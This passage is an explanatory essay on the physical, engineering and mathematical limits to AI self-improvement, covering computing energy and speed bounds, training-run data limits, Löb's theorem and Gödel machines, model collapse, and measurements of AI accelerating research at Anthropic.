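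Even Landauer's minimum isn't absolute, because it applies only to operations that lose information. AND loses information because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which pair produced it. NOT just swaps 0 and 1, so its input can always be recovered from its output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation with reversible steps like NOT, which have no minimum energy. A practical reversible computer would need very different chips.

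### How fast matter can compute

Energy also limits a computer's speed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where h is Planck's constant, so it can do at most 4E/h operations a second. If all the energy in the computer's mass went into computing, E would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not raise the total, because each would run more slowly.

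Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit of c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. According to Lloyd, other physicists objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle. The difference hardly matters here, because Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10^35 times the speed of an H100, or 119 doublings away, and Lloyd warns that no one may ever reach it. Ordinary computers are far slower than the limit because almost all their energy is in the mass of their parts and they use billions of electrons to store one bit.

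The speed of light is a more practical constraint. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. A signal needs at least a microsecond (about 1,800 cycles) to cross 300 metres, and at least 67 milliseconds (about 120 million cycles) to reach the other side of the Earth. Adding chips lets a computer do more things at once, but it can't speed up a chain of steps that must wait for signals from far away.

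### How much more efficient silicon can become

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far the present kind of chip can improve. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. Most of its energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

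- Q is the energy to switch one transistor, which must be well above Landauer's minimum for the chip to be reliable.
- N is the number of transistors that switch in each operation. The model assumes that each also charges one wire.
- C is how much charge a given length of wire holds per volt, and L is the wire's average length.
- V is the voltage.

Wires account for a larger share of a chip's energy use as transistors shrink. A smaller transistor takes much less energy to switch, but the charge needed per centimetre of wire has hardly changed since 2007.

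Nobody knows the best achievable value of any of these quantities, so Ho and colleagues gave each a wide range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew random combinations of values. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations, which is about 200 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

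The energy efficiency of such chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. A 200-fold gain is almost eight doublings, which at that rate would take from 2023 until about 2044. A 40-fold gain would take until about 2037, and a 1,000-fold gain until about 2050. If AI speeds up chip design, chips will reach the limit sooner.

Electricity has been a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. But if chips become much cheaper, their energy use will set a minimum price for computing. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the 10^24 operations in 30 years of human learning would cost about $20,000 on H100s running at full speed, and still about $100 on the best possible silicon.

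The estimate assumes digital chips that separate memory from processing, store information as electric charge and turn nearly all their switching energy into heat. Chips that calculate inside their memory, communicate by light or recover the switching energy could be more energy-efficient. Forethought estimates that efficiency could improve about a millionfold if new designs come close to Landauer's limit, and reversible computing might improve it further.

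### Moving data between chips

A big training run splits its work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a three-month run could be. With H100s and ordinary network links, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data once a run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 operations. Beyond about 2 × 10^31, the run can't finish in three months with any number of chips.

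The lower limit comes mainly from bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can move each second. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to load one byte from its main memory, so it must use each number many times to run at full speed. When a company divides the same work among more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece and can reuse each number fewer times.

The upper limit comes from latency, the delay before each result is ready. Training has to go through a model's layers in order, and it has to finish one batch of text before starting the next. The calculation goes like this:

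1. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 multiplications of large tables of numbers, one after another, for each batch.
2. Each takes at least nine microseconds, including communication, so a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion batches. At four million tokens (words or pieces of words) each, that is about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
4. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model of about 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
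5. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^31 in total.

In late 2024 the lower limit was about 100 times the size of the largest run so far. At the growth rate of the time, companies would reach it in about three years and the upper limit in about seven. But even a run of 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so companies might run out of money first.

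Better hardware could raise the lower limit. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, cutting all delays tenfold raises it to 10^29, and connecting every chip with the fast links now used inside a single server raises it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10^31, though they call these assumptions perhaps unrealistically optimistic. Larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers could help more. If the useful batch size grows as quickly as one DeepSeek study suggests, the lower limit rises to 3 × 10^33. The limits depend on the square of several uncertain quantities, so they could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 even without new technology.

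Both limits scale with the square of a training run's length, which creates a problem for rapid self-improvement. If a company cuts its training runs from 90 days to nine and changes nothing else, both limits fall a hundredfold. The largest efficient run is then about 2 × 10^26 operations, not much more than companies already used in 2024. Companies would therefore find it hard to make rounds of pretraining both much shorter and much larger. This doesn't restrict how many AI researchers a company can run, because separate copies rarely need to exchange data. Companies could also still find algorithms that need smaller training runs.

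### Factories, power stations and data centres

A company can install better software on all its chips within days, but making and running more chips requires factories, buildings and electricity. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Data centres take less time to build. Construction at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, and the first buildings were running by September 2025.

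Power can take longer than either. A large gas-fired power station takes two or three years to build, but by 2025 the main turbine makers had sold most of their output for the next several years, so a station ordered then might not open until about 2030. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear power station in Georgia each took about ten years from first concrete to commercial operation, which began in 2023 and 2024.

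These delays limit how quickly growth can speed up, but they don't prevent steady growth, because companies began many projects years ago. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, they will improve about 50-fold in the time it took to build the Arizona factory. Software gains would therefore come first even if AI were equally good at improving software and designing factories.

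AI could eventually shorten construction too. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will begin by directing human workers, which requires no new robots and could make those workers at least as productive as today's best. Robots would follow once people couldn't work any more efficiently. But someone would have to build the robots, and permits and slow deliveries could delay even a perfectly planned project.

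### Whether physical limits exclude runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive conditions under which limited power and bandwidth would prevent AI's capability, I, from reaching infinity at a finite date. Their main inequality is

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the hardware limit, set by whichever of power, memory and data links is scarcest. Φ(I) is how much faster AI improves on the same hardware as its capability, I, increases. The paper proves that capability can't become infinite at a finite date if the hardware limit stays finite and Φ(I) grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I.

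The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about Φ. Suppose capability I starts at 1 and hardware fixes φ at 1 per year. If Φ(I) equals I, capability grows about 2.7-fold a year and never becomes infinite. If Φ(I) equals I², it becomes infinite after one year on the same hardware. Halving the power would only postpone this to two years. Jafari and colleagues accept that sufficiently strong feedback produces a singularity "even with frozen resources".

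In Jones's equation with a fixed stock of chips, Φ corresponds to A^(1+λ−β), which grows no faster than A only if returns to research (r) are 1 or less. The theorem therefore assumes that r is 1 or less, but the estimates of r don't settle whether it is. A simpler argument does rule out infinite improvement. A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best, and improvement on that machine has to end there.

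Another problem is that capability, as they measure it, can't become infinite, whatever the hardware or the feedback. Their measure tracks how far a model's errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards the lowest possible level. If a model makes errors 8% of the time and the minimum is 1%, its score can rise by at most the natural logarithm of eight, about 2.1.

They also propose a statistical test to certify that AI progress is safe from a singularity. The test estimates an exponent that must stay at or below 1, and it counts a failure to show that the exponent is above 1 as part of the proof of safety. If the estimate were 1.1 with a standard error of 0.2, the test couldn't rule out a value below 1, so progress could pass even though the best estimate is above the safe limit. Noisier data would make it even easier to pass. A proper safety test would require strong evidence that the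 exponent is below 1.

### How many doublings remain

If infinite growth is impossible, it is useful to know how much more growth is possible. Forethought estimates this separately for software, chip design and the number of chips, in a note it describes as rough.

| Source of improvement | Room for improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | 40 |
| Chip design, present technology | 200 | 8 |
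| Chip design, close to Landauer's minimum | 10^6 | 20 |
| Number of chips, using solar power on Earth | 10^5 | 17 |
| Number of chips, using all the Sun's output | 10^14 | 47 |

Because the improvements multiply, their doublings can be added. Software, better chip designs and solar power on Earth together allow about 77 doublings. The figures for the number of chips assume that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, that its share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold.

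The software figure is the least certain. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would take 10^29 operations to train, compared with 10^24 for a person's lifetime of learning. This suggested that software could become at least 100,000 times as efficient. Forethought then added another four to ten orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. If a current model takes only 10^27 operations to train and learns as much from each operation as Forethought assumed, the total falls from 9–15 orders of magnitude to 7–13.

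Even so, a distant ceiling has little effect at first. Ord gives the example of the standard equation for growth that levels off. In that equation, a ceiling a million times above the present level slows growth today by one part in a million.

Diminishing returns could matter much sooner. If Jones's equation held for all 40 software doublings, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of six months as before, the doublings would take a total of about four and a half years at an r of 1.2 and about 2,700 years at 0.8. The last doublings would take longer in both cases because r must fall near the limit. But even if the limit were only ten doublings away, AI could become about a thousand times as efficient within a few years if r stayed near 1.2 for most of those doublings.

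## Mathematical limits on self-improvement

Logic and mathematics set limits that faster chips can't remove. There are true statements that a given set of axioms can't prove, questions that no program can answer in every case, and sequences that a given program can't predict. Critics of the intelligence explosion draw three different conclusions from these results: that nobody can prove an AI will improve, that an AI can't improve for ever, and that it will improve slowly.

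None of these implies the others. A company that tries thousands of changes and keeps the ones that score best could make its AI a thousand times as efficient in a year without proving anything, while an AI that proves every change worthwhile might become only 1% more efficient a year. Any machine with finite memory must eventually stop improving, but it could stop next year or after an enormous gain.

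### Rewriting only after a proof

The strictest design for a self-improving AI is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with one part that works on a task and another that searches for proofs about the whole program, including the proof searcher itself. It works like this:

1. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its goal. The goal is a number to maximise, called utility.
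2. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof that making one of them now would give higher expected utility than keeping the present code.
3. If it finds a proof, the program makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, even the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present code, it can go on searching for a better rewrite, so a proof that a rewrite beats keeping the code also shows that it beats waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. The proof may be easy if, for example, a rewrite takes a moment and doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher for years, because the machine needn't calculate the exact utility. But if the axioms describe the machine's surroundings wrongly, a rewrite with a valid proof can make the machine worse.

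Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms includes ordinary arithmetic and a computer can list the axioms, some true statements have no proof in that system. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. That claim could be true but unprovable, so the machine may have to ignore some good rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts this and adds that a real machine would also miss any improvement whose proof needed more time or memory than the machine had.

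This limits self-improvement only if an AI needs a proof before every change and most of the important improvements lack one. AI companies today don't require proofs. They try a change and keep it if the model tests better. Even systems named after the Gödel machine work this way. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, study coding agents that edit their own code and are selected by their test results. They found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve, so they select for promising lineages as well as high scores. Without proofs, some changes will turn out to be mistakes, but the system can use improvements that no one could have proved in advance.

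### Trusting a successor

A Gödel machine that considers replacing its proof searcher faces a further problem, which comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a proof system that includes arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". It seems harmless for T to accept that if it proves φ, then φ is true. But Löb showed that

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

By Löb's theorem, a proof system T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only if T can already prove the statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a limit on a proof system's trust in itself. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, this would cover the statement 0 = 1, and T would then prove that 0 = 1.

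In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this limit to an AI that modifies itself. They considered an AI that takes an action only after the proof system T proves it safe, and that is designing a faster successor with the same rule. The AI can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will meet situations that the first AI hasn't considered. It needs the general principle that whatever T proves safe really is safe, and T can't prove that principle. So the AI can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one with a weaker proof system, but that successor would need a weaker one still. If the AI started with the strongest of 100 such systems, the process would end after 99 successors.

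Simple repairs can cause the opposite problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows how an AI that trusts its future versions too easily can put off an important task forever. Suppose it must press a button once, on any day. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will ensure the button is pressed, so no version ever presses it.

Researchers have found several better ways around Löb's theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed endless chains of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The same paper adds a notion of "assertible", weaker than "true", so that a system can endorse its own theorems as assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the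 rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief. Limiting an agent's memory and speed does not by itself avoid the theorem, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version for agents with limited resources.

The simplest way around the obstacle is to stop requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper studies agents that maximise expected utility, and its first theorem covers an agent that chooses in advance how to respond to every possible situation. If results depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it reaches its decisions, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because some plan without modification leads to the same behaviour.

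This theorem is about stability rather than improvement. It assumes that thinking uses no time or other resources, so the agent has no reason to make itself faster, and an agent that has planned for everything doesn't need to trust a successor's judgement. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, Demski and colleagues first had to assume that its separate choices work well together, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then tried to replace this assumption with more realistic ones, and they describe all their results as sketches.

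Löb's theorem therefore matters most to people who want a guarantee that an AI's safety properties will survive many rounds of self-modification. It does little to slow a company that accepts good evidence instead of proof. Human engineers already train other engineers without being able to prove that their own reasoning is sound.

### No general test, but many particular ones

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can test every program for a given behaviour, such as playing only legal chess moves, and always give the right answer. This holds for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

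To see why, suppose such a tester existed for legal chess. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q to the end, ignores its result and then plays legal chess. The new program plays legal chess only if Q finishes, so we could use the tester to determine whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every Q. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for self-improvement, that no general procedure can decide whether a modification makes a program better.

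This would prevent self-improvement only if an AI had to judge every possible rewrite. It needs only enough good rewrites that it can judge, and it can reject the rest. Programmers have proved many programs correct, including most of CompCert, a compiler that turns C code into instructions for a processor. CompCert's developers wrote it with the proof in mind, which made it much easier to verify than an arbitrary program.

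Rice's theorem also depends on having no time limit. Running a program for 12 days is enough to find out whether it answers a million given questions within one second each. Schmidhuber similarly argues that infinite sets of inputs are irrelevant to a machine that will face a limited number of events in its lifetime.

Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a system should accept a change to itself only if the change comes with a proof that it preserves important properties. Those properties would then survive any number of rewrites, without the need for a method that can test every possible program. This approach suits properties with an exact definition, such as never writing outside an assigned area of memory. It is much harder to apply to a neural network's judgement, because nobody can define good judgement exactly.

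### How much a program can add to itself

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly requires a program about as long as the record itself. In a review of the limits on self-improving software, Yampolskiy (2015) discusses an argument that Kolmogorov complexity limits how much a program can improve by itself.

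Suppose a program P₀ receives nothing from outside and writes a successor, P₁, which writes P₂, and so on. Anyone who has P₀ can obtain the nth successor by running the chain and stopping at n. So

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(n) + c

where c is a small constant. It takes only about 20 bits, plus a small overhead, to specify a number up to a million, so a million generations of self-improvement add almost no complexity. If greater intelligence always required much greater complexity, a closed program could never become much more intelligent.

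The inequality is correct, but chess shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. AlphaZero started with the rules and random play, and after a few hours of games against itself it could beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. Its trained network contains millions of numbers, but a small file containing the rules, the learning method, the seed for the random numbers and the length of the training is enough to reproduce it. Its Kolmogorov complexity therefore hardly rose as it went from random moves to superhuman play.

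A program of a few dozen lines could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish, because there are about 10^120 possible games by a well-known estimate. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it does not measure AlphaZero's improvement, which consisted of turning a large but feasible amount of computing into skill it could use quickly.

The argument does rule out learning facts that don't follow from what the program started with. No closed program can deduce the mass of an unknown particle or next year's fashions. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, discusses a related theorem by Leonid Levin, which shows that adding random guesses has only a tiny probability of helping. But Zenil also points out that two programs with the same limit can perform very differently, because one finds a useful pattern in the time available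 and the other doesn't. The systems AI companies build also aren't closed, since they keep receiving new data and experimental results.

In a related result, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in 2006 that powerful predictors must be complex. In his setting, a predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next digit, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, one can build a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of up to n bits of complexity must therefore have about n bits of complexity itself. Legg also showed that for any set of axioms, predictors above a certain power exist, but the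 axioms can't be used to prove that they are that powerful.

Together with the inequality, this limits how far a closed program can improve itself. A program with a complexity of one million bits can't turn itself into a predictor that learns every sequence of up to two million bits, however long it runs. But an AI doesn't have to learn every sequence, especially not those built to defeat it. It can also gain complexity by learning from outside data, as leading models do when they train on terabytes of it.

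Zenil found evidence that training a language model on text doesn't automatically produce ideal prediction. Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it exactly, so Zenil built a small version that covers 177,591 simple rules for sequences made from three symbols. If such a predictor gives a tenth of its weight to a simple method based on counting symbols, it can never trail that method by more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Zenil then tested 26 versions of open language models on the same kind of sequence. The best model trailed the counting method by 4.5 bits on its worst 24-symbol sequence, and the median gap was 36.5 bits. But the models had to guess digits without tools, and Zenil accepts that a language model could be part of a larger system that searches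 for programs.

### Training on a model's own output

If a language model learns only from text that its predecessor wrote, it can at best copy its predecessor. In practice it loses some material, and rare material disappears first. A phrase that makes up one in a million of the predecessor's outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million, and if it is absent, no later model can learn it from the data.

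Zenil analyses an exact version of this loss. In the simplest case, each model copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous model, and the chance that two random outputs differ falls on average by a fraction 1/N each round. With 1,000 samples, that chance would halve about every 700 rounds. With a billion samples, the loss would be negligible. Real models can degrade much faster because they also make learning errors, which their successors copy.

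In experiments published in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's text, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

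The amount of real data needed depends on how well each model learns. Zenil supposes that a share α of each round's training data is real and the rest comes from the previous model. If learning is perfect, each round multiplies the gap between the model and reality by 1 − α. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, concluded that collapse was inevitable if the share of real data shrank towards zero. The later version corrects this:

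- If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of its original size, and eventually to nothing.
- If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains for ever.

Only the first set of shares adds up to infinity. Learning errors make the condition stricter. If every round adds a random error of the same typical size, even the first set isn't enough, because errors build up faster than the real data can correct them. A constant share of 10% would hold the accumulated error to about 2.3 times that of a single round.

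Developers can also keep their old data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data each round with adding to it. In a simple linear model, replacing all the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times as large. If developers add each round's output to the existing data, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times its original size. They also found that adding data prevented collapse in small language models and image models. Keeping old data doesn't make artificial text as good as real text. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Elvis Dohmatob and others in which even a tiny fraction of artificial data stopped larger training sets from bringing further gains.

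### What counts as an outside signal

A self-improvement loop can avoid collapse without improving. To improve, it needs something that separates better outputs from worse ones, but this doesn't have to be text written by people. Zenil accepts program tests, proof checkers, laboratory experiments and the rules of a game, because the model's confidence doesn't affect their results. A proof checker is a short program, so by the Kolmogorov argument it adds almost no information. It still helps, because running it gives the model a result it didn't have before.

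Users can also supply an outside signal. A programmer's report that the code crashed gives the model much more information about the world than a user's approval of an answer. A second AI model is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In an exploratory analysis of the digit tests, Zenil found that models from the same family departed from the simple rules in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families (0.29).

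Zenil also compared three learning loops for identifying the short program that produced a sequence. The first learned only from its own predictions. The second could check against the true sequence at random points, and the third could check at the points expected to be most useful, based on the candidate programs.

| Source of feedback | Accuracy after 14 rounds | Correct program found |
|---|---|---|
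| Its own predictions | 54% | 2% |
| Random outside checks | 99% | 88% |
| Chosen outside checks | 100% | 100% |

All three loops were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency did not reveal that the first was failing. The experiment illustrates this clearly, but it is a poor guide to how much checking a frontier model needs because it used tiny programs and perfectly reliable checks.

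Research on real systems supports the same conclusion. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank kinds of feedback, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that models that criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few attempts.

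Zenil concludes that AGI and superintelligence are not near unless AI can build explicit models of how things work, such as programs or equations, and test them. But a neural network that learned to write such models, run them and revise them after failures would meet this requirement. Coding agents already do this for many tasks, so the theorem is a weak argument against the self-improvement that AI companies are attempting. It is a better argument against a loop in which AI writes both the training material and the tests, with no outside check on whether the tests have become too easy.

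### Hard problems and chaos

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra intelligence or computing power brings little progress. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about 10 more items, and one a million times as fast only about 20 more. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess is such a problem, because the time any algorithm needs to play perfectly grows exponentially as the board gets larger.

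If progress in AI required exact solutions to such problems, even exponential growth in computing power would bring only steady, linear gains. But AI can usually manage with a good solution instead of the best one. AlphaZero can beat people at chess without playing perfectly. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding exactly the right settings for a network with only three artificial neurons can be as hard as planning the shortest route through many cities, a notoriously difficult problem. Companies still train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, because they don't need the best possible settings.

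Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once its error is 100 times the original measurement error. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Making the measurements a thousand times as accurate would add only about 20 days, and less in the real atmosphere, where errors at small scales grow faster. A superintelligent forecaster would face the same limit. Chaos is less of an obstacle to acting than to predicting, since a pilot can land safely without predicting each gust. Designing better AI also doesn't depend on long-range forecasts of chaotic systems.

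Where neither calculation nor prediction gives an answer, an AI has to test its ideas, which takes time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates how much greater intelligence would help. In Luuk's model, a researcher with intelligence β picks a useful idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of all the ideas are useful, the chance of testing a useful one is

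β + (1 − β)r

A researcher with a β of 0.9 finds useful ideas 1.7 times as fast as one with a β of 0.1 if half of all ideas are useful, and 4.8 times as fast if one in ten is. The advantage can never exceed ninefold, the ratio of the two values of β. The length of each test also matters. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose the best available idea took 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took 100.

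Unlike the theorems about proof and complexity, this result is directly about speed, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Luuk chose the values of β rather than measuring them, and if the value for people were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the maximum advantage would be 900-fold. The model also fixes the list of ideas and the length of each test. A more intelligent AI might think of ideas that aren't on the list, or replace a slow experiment with a fast simulation.

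## How strong the feedback loop is now

The theoretical limits don't show how much AI speeds up AI research today, so researchers have tried to measure it. They have counted code, timed programmers, polled staff and tracked how fast new models improve. The results are easy to misread, because programmers can work twice as fast without doubling the pace of their company's research. Research can also speed up a lot without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining.

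### What AI companies report

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into the company's shared software. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Engineers also produced much more. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. (Elsewhere in the same essay Anthropic measures the rise from 2021–2025, so the baseline is slightly uncertain.)

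Anthropic writes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to those errors for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work. People also have to review Claude's code, and Anthropic reports that this review has become a new bottleneck.

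Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement too. It picked 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better answer 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. The improvement between models is informative, but the percentages don't show how often the models beat researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people did badly. On 127 other moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

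According to Naam, OpenAI's figures show that its models succeeded without help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. That fits his estimate that their 80% horizon on real research is only about 15 minutes. Naam also describes a chart from Anthropic in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

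These figures measure autonomy more than speed. If a model does a four-hour job in ten minutes and a researcher spends half an hour correcting it, the researcher still saves more than three hours, but under OpenAI's measure the job would not count as done without help.

### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR (2026), worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research. If people spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and the amount of code has since grown M-fold, a standard economic formula gives

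gain in a researcher's output = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The true figure could be higher, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code.

The formula treats code and other work as partly interchangeable, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The result depends less on this assumption than on the other inputs. If the two kinds of work could replace each other perfectly, eight times the code would mean a fourfold gain instead of 2.8, and if they could hardly replace each other, the gain would still be just above twofold. If researchers spent only a quarter of their time on coding, the formula would give 1.7. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, M is 4 rather than 8, and the gain is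 twofold.

A more productive researcher still needs chips for experiments. If labour and computing power have equal weight in research and an elasticity of substitution of 1, multiplying labour by 2.8 raises research effort only about 1.7-fold. Researchers could therefore produce eight times as much code while doing less than twice as much research, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

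### Trials and surveys

The best-known experiment on AI and programming found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese article on the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

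The slowdown is out of date, as it applied to early models and to people who knew their own code extremely well. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because most later estimates of AI's effect on research rely on self-reports. Those developers misjudged the time they needed by a factor of about 1.5. If people who report a fourfold gain are making the same error, their actual gain is about 2.7-fold.

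METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, whom it paid $50 an hour. By then many developers relied on AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. Suppose AI lets a developer finish two of ten tasks five times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, the trial will show no benefit. METR (2026) warned that the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the trial, and began to redesign it.

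Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. Speed can rise more than value because people spend the saved time on less important tasks. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff reported smaller gains than other respondents, which METR gives as one reason to doubt the size of the reported gains.

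In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the question and say how long people had spent on their answers. *My picture of the present in AI*, which gives an outside estimate from about the same time, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6-fold, up from 1.4-fold at the start of the year.

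By autumn, self-reported productivity gains had risen again. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, so they are better evidence of a rising trend than of a twelvefold gain. If research at Anthropic had become 12 times as fast, its models should have improved much more quickly than they did.

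### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR looked at the models as well as at what staff said. It compared how fast the models improved on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year brought about as much progress as two years had before.

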